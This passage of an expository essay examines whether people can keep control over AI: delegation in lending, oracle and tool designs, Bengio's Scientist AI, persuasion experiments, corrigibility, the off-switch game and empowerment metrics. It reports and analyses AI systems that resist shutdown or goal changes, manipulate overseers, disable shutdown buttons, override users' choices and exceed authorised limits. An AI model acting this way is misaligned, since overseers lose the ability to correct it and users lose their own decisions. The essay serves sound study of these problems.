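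Liability can keep human review in place by raising *L*. If courts made the lenders pay $500 for each error instead of $300, both would keep their reviewers. But liability favors whichever arrangement makes fewer errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that once the AI is the better decider, it tends to do better alone than with a person, so a company afraid of lawsuits would then remove the person. To keep people deciding after that, lawmakers would have to value human decisions for their own sake and accept some extra errors.

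Customers may already give lenders a reason to keep people involved in decisions. Many would pay more to have a person hear their appeal against a refused loan, and if enough of them chose lenders on that basis, lenders would no longer profit from dropping human review. But a customer can usually tell only that she spoke to someone. If the employee reads out whatever the system recommends, the AI has still made the decision, even though she paid more for a person to hear her appeal.

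### When delegation becomes permanent

If both lenders drop human review, they have delegated a great deal, but they could reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes this kind of delegation from permanent human disempowerment, which it defines as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen while people stayed alive and prosperous.

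They describe a path in which people transfer important authority to AI, their ability to act for themselves erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Only then is the loss permanent. Each step needs its own evidence, because people who have transferred authority may still have decision rights that work in practice, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

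The figures on Anthropic's staff and on users who stop approving each action are evidence for only the first step of this path. The research on fading skills is relevant to the second step, though much of it is inconclusive. Kulveit and colleagues offer reasons, so far only theoretical, to expect the third, since people have taken power back through strikes, tax revenue and soldiers who can refuse orders.

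Sienicki and Sienicki also compare what AI systems can do with society's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt them. They call the difference the capability-control gap, and admit that nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. A widening gap doesn't prove that people have lost control, because society may have started with more capacity than it needed.

The lenders could restore review, but neither will go first, because if one did so alone, its profit would fall from $2.5 million to $1.8 million. If they restored it together, each would earn $3 million again.

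That offer can stop being worthwhile. Suppose the old reviewers have left and their replacements, who learned the job from the AI's own decisions, prevent only half as many errors. A review that costs $2 now saves only $1.50, so the lenders would lose money by bringing review back, even if both agreed to do it. They could still pay to train better reviewers, so the loss isn't permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense. It would be much closer to permanent if nobody remained who knew how to train them, and if borrowers and regulators had lost the power to make the lenders pay.

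## Whether an AI can be kept to giving advice

The two lenders could drop human review only because their AI could approve loans by itself. If it could only answer questions, someone would still have to read each answer and act on it. Several researchers have proposed keeping AI in an advisory role by building it without the ability to act on its own.

### Designs without an action step

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Confinement stops it from acting, since it has no other connection with the world. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises Bostrom's discussion. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the solutions to certain puzzles, and people could put more effort into checking a random sample of the others. But an oracle built to answer well still has a goal.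 It might lead its users towards easy questions, or give answers that make the world simpler and therefore easier to predict. Even if an oracle works perfectly, whoever controls it gains enormous power.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to leave out the AI's goal as well. His example of a *tool AI* was Google Maps, which takes a start, a destination and traffic data and recommends a route. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings and get another. Like an agent, a tool AI calculates which action would score highest on some measure, but it displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives instead of carrying the action out.

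Therefore, only the programmers' choice of the last step stops a tool AI from acting, and they could easily change that choice. The AI might even recommend the change. The short essay *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks for the best plan within her resources, those resources include the AI itself, which is unusually effective, so the best plan may be to let it do the work.

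The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has proposed the most detailed design. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it *Scientist AI*. It takes in a question *X*, with some context, and a possible answer *Y*, and gives out the probability that *Y* is true. For the patient with the irregular heartbeat, *X* might be her records and the plan to start a blood thinner, and *Y* might be "she has a stroke within five years". One part of the system proposes theories that explain its data *D*, and another averages what the theories predict:

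*P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)*

The sum includes every theory *T*, and a theory gets more weight if it is simple and fits the data. If a theory with a weight of 0.7 puts her risk at 5% and another with a weight of 0.3 puts it at 20%, the answer is 9.5%. An adviser who believed only the more likely theory would tell her 5% and miss any danger that only the other theory predicted.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it can only output probabilities, and its training is meant to leave it without any preference about what happens. Each query has one correct probability given the theories and data, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects, though real systems only approximate this.

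Scientist AI's designers also admit that a user could turn it into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, then carry out each answer. They suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but say that technical measures would need the support of laws and treaties. The design is meant to keep an adviser from becoming an agent by itself, which is a different problem from keeping its owners from turning it into one.

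### Why advisers tend to become agents

Gwern expects owners to let an advisory AI act for them, because they usually want a result and advice is only a step towards it. A driver, for example, asks for directions because she wants to reach her destination. People also slow things down. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most *1/h* times faster. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay in each trade can at most double its speed, however fast its software becomes.

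Gwern uses "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help, as an example of what happens to the person being advised. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people won by choosing well among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people's contribution shrank mostly to preparing openings.

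Gwern's more original claim is that learning to choose actions also makes an AI better at answering questions. Suppose a system has to find which of 1,000 doses of a drug is the lowest that damages cells, and each test shows only whether one dose is harmful. If the doses are tested at random, it would probably need hundreds of tests to find the exact threshold. If it can choose which doses to test, it can start in the middle, rule out half the remaining range with each test and finish in about ten. The Go-playing program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but it needed to play against itself to become superhuman.

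An agent can also behave like a tool whenever acting wouldn't help. Gwern concludes that the best agent will always be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when to do nothing.

This second argument is weaker against an advisory AI than it first appears. Developers could let an AI make many choices while it learns and still sell it as an adviser. AlphaGo could have learned from playing itself and then only suggested moves to a human player, and a system that chooses its own laboratory tests needs no power over patients. But Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to this kind of training, because a system rewarded for results may come to prefer some outcomes over others. The training that produces the best-informed adviser might therefore also lead it to shape its advice toward the outcomes it prefers.

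Gwern's economic argument also has opponents. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), for example, argues that narrow tools will win in the market despite the advantages of agents.

### What developers built in 2025 and 2026

So far, the largest developers have moved towards agents, as Gwern predicted. By June 2025, OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents that could plan and act, aiming to create virtual employees, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Developers were also rewarding models for sequences of actions that solved maths and coding problems. The best score on one test of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. That rise fits Gwern's claim that acting improves ability, although scores on published problems can exaggerate progress.

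The trend continued in 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI intended the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Users with more experience of Anthropic's coding agent also more often let it work without approvals.

People still use AI for advice, and hundreds of millions talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Many of those conversations take place in ChatGPT, where OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone who opens a chatbot for advice may increasingly be using a system that could also act, with only its settings and instructions keeping it to advice. Developers reported in 2026 that some advanced models did not reliably stay within authorised limits, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly for this reason, with no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează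 GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report.

That decision also shows that developers sometimes pass up a more autonomous product. Gwern allowed for this. He expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but not to remove the pressure to adopt them.

### The Scientist AI programme

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio wants Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents, and thinks it must be at least as smart as the agents it monitors. LawZero therefore hopes to show that the method works on a small scale, then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a full-sized version.

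By January 2026 he had become much more confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He also acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs (Infobae, *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución*, 2026).

The programme's main result so far is a mathematical argument, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would label the training data so that the system distinguishes "someone claimed *X*" from "*X* is true" and learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that separate, inspectable code would handle any actions, such as searching or using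 other software.

To cause serious harm, such a system would have to give many false reassurances that all fitted together. The researchers argue that few possible systems would do this by chance, and that training would have no reason to seek them out. They prove that, under their assumptions,

*chance of a dangerous system ≤ C · R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous systems among systems that do equally well on the training objective, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. As an illustration, if one system in a million were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous system would be at most one in 10,000. The researchers give theoretical reasons for expecting *C* and *R* to be small.

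The result doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of the system, or interactions between several such systems. Bengio and colleagues describe what data labelling must achieve but don't give a finished method for it. In 2025, they knew of no work that had tried the underlying inference methods at the scale of leading AI models. Scientist AI is therefore not yet an alternative that a hospital could buy. Bengio is calling on companies, governments and AI researchers to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

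### How advice gives power

Even a finished Scientist AI would affect what people do, because they would act on its answers. Gwern points out that Google Maps and Waze don't control any cars, but so many drivers follow their directions that the apps change traffic, sometimes for the worse.

An adviser has more influence still if it chooses which options to mention and how to describe them. Suppose the blood thinner lowers the patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2% and raises her risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 2%. The system could truthfully tell her that the drug cuts her risk of a stroke by 60%, that 95 out of 100 patients like her who don't take it have no stroke in a given year, or that it doubles her risk of a serious bleed. If the system can predict that she will accept the drug after hearing the first statement and refuse it after hearing the last, it decides her treatment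 by choosing which one to tell her.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, whom Gwern cites, similarly objected that a tool AI's summary could leave out a drawback or show an option in the best possible light. The analysts in Anthropic's trial saw a mild version of this when their agent argued for one of two sound methods.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how much conversation alone can change opinions, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy on a 100-point scale. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the position, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.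 The table shows how much further each group of human persuaders moved opinions than the control conversation did, and how many more points the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

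The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, their effect was 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control conversation, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

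The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

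When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters of little immediate consequence to them. A patient may listen less to a machine than to a doctor she has known for years, but she may also consult it every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

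In the policy debates, the AI in these experiments won by giving people information, which is also an adviser's job. So a rule against manipulation would leave much of a benevolent adviser's influence in place, even though the adviser, unlike that AI, wouldn't set out to win an argument. Limiting the length and speed of its replies would remove more of that influence, but participants who talked to the slower AI rated both its arguments and what they had learned lower, by about 12 points.

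### Whether a good adviser can avoid steering

An adviser can't avoid influencing people, because every wording has some effect, but it might still avoid choosing its words *for* their effect. A weather forecast changes what people wear, for example, but the forecaster doesn't choose the forecast for that purpose.

One contributor to the forum thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* imagines what could happen without this separation. An AI that has to get rid of a patient's disease might write a report so horrifying that reading it leads to his death, which would also end the disease. The reply is that a tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it. For the blood thinner, a clinic could fix one format in advance, such as how many patients out of 100 have a stroke or a bleed with and without the drug. Whoever designed the format would have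 some influence over every patient, but others could inspect it, and the system couldn't adapt it to her fears.

Goodwill makes it harder to keep an AI to giving advice. Suppose the system expects a patient to refuse a drug because the standard format confuses her, and it knows a different sentence would help her understand. A caring adviser would want to use that sentence, and a system that never changes its wording will sometimes let her make a mistake it could have prevented. But if it changes its wording whenever it expects a bad decision, it is choosing her decisions for her, even if every sentence is true and she would thank it afterwards.

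Honesty alone doesn't always determine what to say, either. Suppose she asks how likely she is to still be taking the drug in a year. If the system says 90%, the answer encourages her, and 90% of patients who hear it do continue. If it says 40%, she loses heart, and 40% of patients who hear that continue. Either forecast would be accurate if the system made it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such answers to separate code around their predictor. That code would follow explicit rules that people can audit, but someone still has to write a rule about which outcome to prefer.

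Their 2025 design offers another way to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, which is to predict what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect on the world. The forecast may then be wrong about the patient, because the AI does exist and has just given it to her.

### More options and more advisers

Karnofsky's tool shows alternatives alongside its first choice. This does little for a patient if the tool picks which three of ten treatments she sees and she can't judge any of them. In chess, having a person choose among the computer's suggestions stopped helping once the computer chose better than people did.

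But chess players all want to win, whereas patients differ in what they want. Offering options can help if each suits a different preference, such as one treatment for people who most fear a stroke and another for people who most fear a bleed. The patient then supplies her preference, which the system may not know, and she can do so without understanding the medicine. She still depends on the system to match treatments to preferences correctly and to include the preferences that matter to her.

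Extra advisers catch most of what the first leaves out only if their failures are independent. In that case, three advisers that each fail to mention a serious drawback in 10% of cases would all miss it in only one case in 1,000. But if they all miss the same drawback in 4% of cases, adding more similar advisers won't bring the figure below 4%.

AI advisers that argue against each other might do less good than they seem to. Each of Hackenburg's participants heard only one side, so the experiments don't show how people would judge between two AIs. But participants were poor at spotting false claims, so they might well side with whichever AI made more false claims. It would probably be safer to give each adviser the same short word limit and ask it what the others had left out. The patient could then ask her doctor about a drawback that one adviser had omitted, without having to decide which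 adviser won the argument.

She would also need advisers from different suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build it could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

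## Whether an AI can be made to protect human choice

If a clinic were treating a patient without her consent, a freedom-protecting AI could defend her right to choose, whereas an AI that only gives advice could do nothing for her. But suppose the patient with the irregular heartbeat tells the system to make all her medical decisions from now on and never ask her about them again. If the system accepts, she no longer makes decisions about her own care, but if it refuses, it overrules a choice she made freely about her own life.

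She may not be making a mistake, since the system is right more often than she is and she finds these decisions frightening. If most people feel as she does, an AI that always accepts will end the arrangement with their consent, while one that always refuses will keep it going against their wishes.

### When someone asks to give up a choice

The philosopher John Stuart Mill considered an extreme version of this problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society should generally let adults run their own lives, even badly, but he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that the man "should be free not to be free", because society respects his choices so that he can direct his own life, and this choice gives up all his later freedom to do so.

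His argument also applies to a benevolent AI, because even a kind owner would leave the man with no choices of his own.

Mill thought the contract should be void, so that the man could still choose to serve but neither the law nor public opinion would hold him to it. An AI could treat the patient the same way. It could start making her medical decisions today, as she asked, and ignore only her attempt to bind her later self, the instruction never to consult her again. If she wanted the decisions back next week, she would get them.

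Some people have good reasons to bind themselves for a while. A patient who knows she panics in hospital might ask the AI to ignore any objection she makes to treatment during the next night. A fixed term lets her do this and still be free to refuse treatment the following morning.

This suggests a middle course, in which the AI accepts only delegations that people can reverse. This rule works well in Mill's case, because the man gives everything away at once. It works less well when the loss is gradual, because a patient can keep the right to take her decisions back after she and her doctor have lost the ability to make them. Suppose she renews the delegation every year, with a 10% chance each year that this ability disappears. Each renewal looks fairly safe, but the chance that the ability is gone after ten years is about 65%.

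To keep the delegation reversible in practice, the AI would have to hand some decisions back regularly, or insist that her doctor practise without it, even if neither of them wanted this. It could ask her to accept that condition at the start, much as airlines require their pilots to train in simulators. But she could then switch to a rival AI without that condition. The AI also cannot keep her choice open just by treating her well. If every other patient delegates, hospitals may stop employing the doctors she would need if she changed her mind.

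### Accepting correction

People can take back decisions, including decisions about the AI itself, only if the AI gives them up. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes what this would require. A corrigible AI tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the AI repairs it or at least tells the programmers. Any new AI it builds must also be corrigible.

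Corrigibility is appealing partly because developers wouldn't have to write down everything people care about. Nayebi (2026) calls it a more "universally neutral" target because it requires only that people can still correct a system that goes astray. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. An AI as persuasive as the one in Hackenburg's experiments could easily exert such influence while obeying every instruction.

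An AI with good intentions may still resist being corrected or shut down. Whatever its goal, an AI can usually achieve more of it by continuing to run. If its goal is patients' health, shutting down means leaving patients untreated. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI would also have reason to resist a change to its goal, even if it knew that its programmers had meant to give it a different one, because it would judge the change by the goal it already had.

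Programmers could try rewarding the AI for shutting down when they press a button, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose the AI gets 10 units of reward if it carries on working and *c* units if they press the button and it shuts down, and they are 50% likely to press it. The AI could change that chance to 10% or 90% by misleading them, but the effort would reduce its reward for carrying on working to 9 units.

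| What the AI does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves the programmers alone | 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Misleads them into not pressing | 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Misleads them into pressing | 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

If the reward *c* is below 7.75, the AI does best by talking people out of pressing the button. If *c* is above 10.25, it does best by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. It leaves them alone only between those values. This range shrinks as manipulation gets easier, and if misleading people took no effort, only a reward of exactly 10 would work. A wider capability gap would probably make people easier to mislead, so designers would have less room for error with the AIs they most need to control.

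At exactly 10, the AI doesn't care whether it shuts down, so it has no reason to resist, but also no reason to repair a broken shutdown button. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their conditions. They also doubted that penalties for deception would help, since an AI that still gained by misleading people would have reason to look for methods the penalty's wording didn't cover.

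### When a well-meaning AI would wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Her decision is evidence about whether the action is good for her. If she decides to switch the AI off, the action was probably bad for her, so an AI that wants what is best for her should let her do it.

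Suppose the action is a change of drug that is worth either +10 or −10 to the patient. The AI thinks it is good with probability *b*. If the AI waits, she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, either stopping a good change or allowing a bad one. The two options are worth

*acting at once: 10b − 10(1 − b) = 20b − 10*

*waiting: 10b(1 − e) − 10(1 − b)e = 10b − 10e*

| AI's confidence that the change is good | Acting at once | Waiting | The AI waits if *e* is below |
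|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.40 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |

When the AI thinks the change is more likely good than bad, it waits only if *e* is less than 1 − *b*, that is, if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If she is wrong a quarter of the time, it waits at 60% confidence and acts without her at 95%. The patient faced nearly the same condition when deciding whether to override the system. An AI that cares only about results will therefore let her override it when it expects that to improve them, which will happen less often as it becomes better informed.

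Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never loses by letting a person decide whether to switch it off, however confident the AI is, if that person always decides correctly. If the AI is already certain what the person wants, it will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. As AI becomes more capable relative to humans, adults start to look like the toddler to the AI, even if their judgment is as good as ever.

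Designers can't solve this just by making the AI less sure of itself. In the same model, an AI that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies accepts oversight more readily but does less good, and this loss is greater when it has many actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the AI can learn what the person wants only by watching whether she uses the switch. If it could learn this in other ways, such as from her medical records, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

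The original analysis used convenient assumptions about how people err and what the AI believes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops them and covers any pattern of beliefs and errors. The AI's choice then depends on five statistics. Whether it waits still depends on how uncertain it is and how well the person makes decisions.

A well-informed AI therefore has little reason to wait unless it values her choice for its own sake. Suppose it counts letting her decide as worth an extra *v* units. If it is 95% confident and she errs a quarter of the time, waiting is worth 7 + *v* and acting is worth 9, so *v* must be more than 2. If the change of drug could do 100 times as much good or harm, *v* would have to be more than 200. An AI that put a fixed value on her choice would therefore leave small decisions to her but make large ones itself, even though she may care most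 about deciding those herself.

Designers could make *v* grow with the stakes, or they could forbid the AI ever to override her refusal. An absolute rule would hold no matter how good the AI's judgment became. It would also hold when she was delirious, unless someone added an exception, and the AI would then have to judge when the exception applied.

### What the AI leaves out

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study an AI that learns what a person cares about from the many orders she gives it. They prove that if her orders don't always serve her own aims, an AI that makes the best use of what it learns will do better for her than one that always obeys. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, and eventually it follows her orders only when they are the best ones available.

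This assumes that the AI is considering the right things. In simulations, Milli and colleagues described each action by ten features and varied how many the AI took into account. An AI that missed some features disobeyed too often, and sometimes served the person worse than blind obedience would have. An AI that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still ended up serving the person better than blind obedience would have.

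A patient might refuse a treatment because she nursed her father through a bleed and dreads having one herself. An AI that tracks only strokes, bleeds and survival would take her refusal for an error. If its model also left out her wish to decide for herself, it would treat every override she made for that reason as a mistake. Despite its good intentions, it would then be least obedient about her freedom to choose, which the arrangement exists to protect.

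Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the AI to detect such gaps. It obeys its first orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether it would have chosen to follow each one using its own method if that order had come first. With one common way of estimating preferences, an AI that considers the right features should nearly always follow a first order. If it would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing something and should keep obeying. In their simulations, this did better than learning without the check when features were missing.

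They conclude that AI should err on the side of obedience for now and, in the long run, decide intelligently when to obey. That last step would end the arrangement examined here, because the patient no longer has real authority if her orders take effect only when the AI agrees with them.

### Keeping people's options open

Another approach is to give the AI the goal of increasing what people are able to do, so that it never has to work out what they want. The measure that researchers use is *empowerment*, roughly how many different outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define the empowerment of a situation *s* as

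*E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)*

*A* is the person's sequence of actions, *S′* is the situation it leads to, and *H* is uncertainty, measured in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about where she will end up and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know her actions. The difference is how much information her actions carry about what happens later. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose those actions.

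If every action has a definite result, a patient's empowerment is log₂ of the number of situations she can reach. A patient who can reach four situations has 2 bits, and one who can reach eight has 3. If a clinic assigns treatments by lottery, its patients have 0 bits, no matter how many treatments it offers, because nothing they do affects which one they get.

Du and colleagues contrast a robot that clears heavy objects from a corridor with one that picks a person up and carries her to the other end. Both get her there, but the first lets her choose where to go. They tested the idea in a simulation where blocks hemmed in a person on a grid. An assistant that tried to infer her goal from her movements always succeeded when its short list of possible goals included the right one. If she started in the centre and her goal wasn't on the list, it succeeded only 55% of the time, partly because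 it sometimes moved a block onto the square she wanted to reach. An assistant that maximised her empowerment succeeded every time, but she needed about five steps instead of fewer than three.

The researchers then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI copilot. True empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so the copilot used a rough substitute, the spread of positions the craft could reach. Players landed successfully in 33% of attempts with this copilot and in 17% with one that ignored empowerment. They also tended to feel more in control, though that difference could be due to chance, given the number of questions the researchers asked.

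When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing. Landing rules out every other place the craft could have gone, and many important choices also rule out alternatives permanently. A patient can't undo having had an operation, for example. An AI that aimed only to maximize the number of her options would have a reason to keep her from choosing one.

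Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could achieve, allowing for her knowledge and her mistakes. If *V(g)* is the chance that she would reach goal *g* if she wanted it, her power in bits is

*W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ*

The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. With *ζ* at 2, two goals she can certainly reach give her 1 bit. Four goals she would reach only half the time give her 0 bits, because 4 × (1/2)² is 1 and log₂ 1 is 0.

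In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, an AI with this aim would ask a person to confirm an irreversible order and then obey, since otherwise she would never really have had that choice. In a simple case where she errs 10% of the time, it asks twice. That seems a good way to treat the patient who wants to hand over every decision, but the AI would also consider the power she would lose later. Heitzig and Potham expect it to give people the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they probably won't, and it might treat permanent delegation the same way.

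The AI would also offer people fewer options if it thought they chose badly. With *ζ* at 2, the best number of options is about *e^β* − 1, where *β* measures how reliably a person picks the option that suits her goal. A person with a *β* of 3 gets about 19 options, and one with a *β* of 2 gets about six. Having fewer options may well help her, but because the AI estimates *β*, it also decides how much choice she can handle.

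The analysis exposes a conflict with corrigibility. If the AI has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it, it will usually disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It may disable the pause button too if it believes it is greatly empowering people. It may also mislead people about what others are likely to do, if false beliefs would help them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham say that reducing people's dependence on the AI would require a further change, such as making it plan for the chance that it will malfunction.

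They report only one experiment, a small one set in a grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach and for tests with real people.

### One person's options and another's

An AI that protects everyone's choices has to compare them. Heitzig and Potham give each person a score of −2^(−*W*), where *W* is the person's power in bits, and add up the scores. The same change in power therefore counts for more when a person has little of it. Someone with 1 bit, a single yes-or-no choice, scores −0.5, and would score −1 if the AI took that choice away. Giving more power to one other person who already had at least 1 bit could never make up for that loss.

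The combined gains of several such people could outweigh her loss, however. Each person who goes from 1 bit to 2 gains 0.25, so three gain 0.75, more than the 0.5 she loses. The rule would protect her last choice against any one neighbour who already has a choice, but it would let the AI sacrifice that choice for a modest benefit to three. To protect her against any number of people, designers would need a fixed limit instead of a sum.

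An assistant that works for only one person may disregard everyone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied helpful AIs in simulated grids that also contained a bystander. The bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending heavily on the assistant's goal and abilities. A patient's assistant might similarly hold appointments at five clinics to keep her options open, leaving fewer for other patients.

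*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to coding assistants. The method trains an assistant to write the parts of a program that a language model finds predictable and then stop, so that the programmer makes the important design decisions. In Anthropic's trial with analysts, the agent steered the methodological choices while also doing the routine work, which suggests why stopping there would be valuable. But a better model will find more of a programmer's decisions predictable, so if the threshold stays the same, the assistant will make more of them for her. These will include some that are easy to predict because she cares about them and always decides them the same way.

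### Rules that developers write

AI companies also tell their models in ordinary language how to treat people's choices. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should have good values of its own but, during the current period of AI development, give priority to not undermining human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist shutdown. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a ranking of instructions, which puts the company's rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users. Under the versions from late 2025, the model should also not adopt aims of its own, such as preserving itself.

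On personal choices, Anthropic's constitution is close to Mill's view. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards respecting her autonomy. The constitution accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, and it urges great caution about giving AI high-stakes power that people couldn't take back. This is roughly the middle course, in which an AI accepts only the delegations people can reverse. But when someone asks Claude to take over her decisions, Claude has to judge what she would endorse on reflection.

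Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts based on rules from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the basic test, each company's own model judged whether that company's models followed its rules. Anthropic's models passed 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored below its average on avoiding political manipulation, which bears directly on people's ability to choose.

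The researchers selected prompts to draw out both good and bad responses, so these figures don't mean that Claude breaks its rules in one conversation out of five. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the Anthropic rules from 2023, so the results can't show how well newer models follow the 2026 constitution. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it didn't reliably stay within authorised limits, which suggests that the problem persists.

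Some apparent failures came from the rules themselves. One OpenAI rule told models to try to prevent imminent harm without overstepping or prescribing a solution, and to give only generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR (chest compressions and rescue breaths for someone whose heart has stopped), and the AI judges marked this as a violation. Ahmed and colleagues think the rule was badly worded, since the instructions could have saved a life. A rule to respect a patient's choices would raise similar problems, and the AI would often have to resolve them itself.

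Training can also work against a written rule. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users more, contrary to OpenAI's specification, and the company blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback. Claude's users tended to give higher ratings to conversations that had more potential to disempower them. A company that writes a rule protecting independent judgment and then trains on such ratings may get a model that follows the ratings rather than the rule.

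### Obedience or independent goodwill

All these rules leave open whom the AI should obey. The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that an *intent-aligned* AI, one that always tries to do what its operators want, would be catastrophically dangerous. It would give them enormous power, which they could use to wage war or set up a dictatorship that no one could remove. The first operators might use this power well, but they could change their minds or lose control of it to someone worse. Friederich thinks that someone would almost certainly misuse it eventually.

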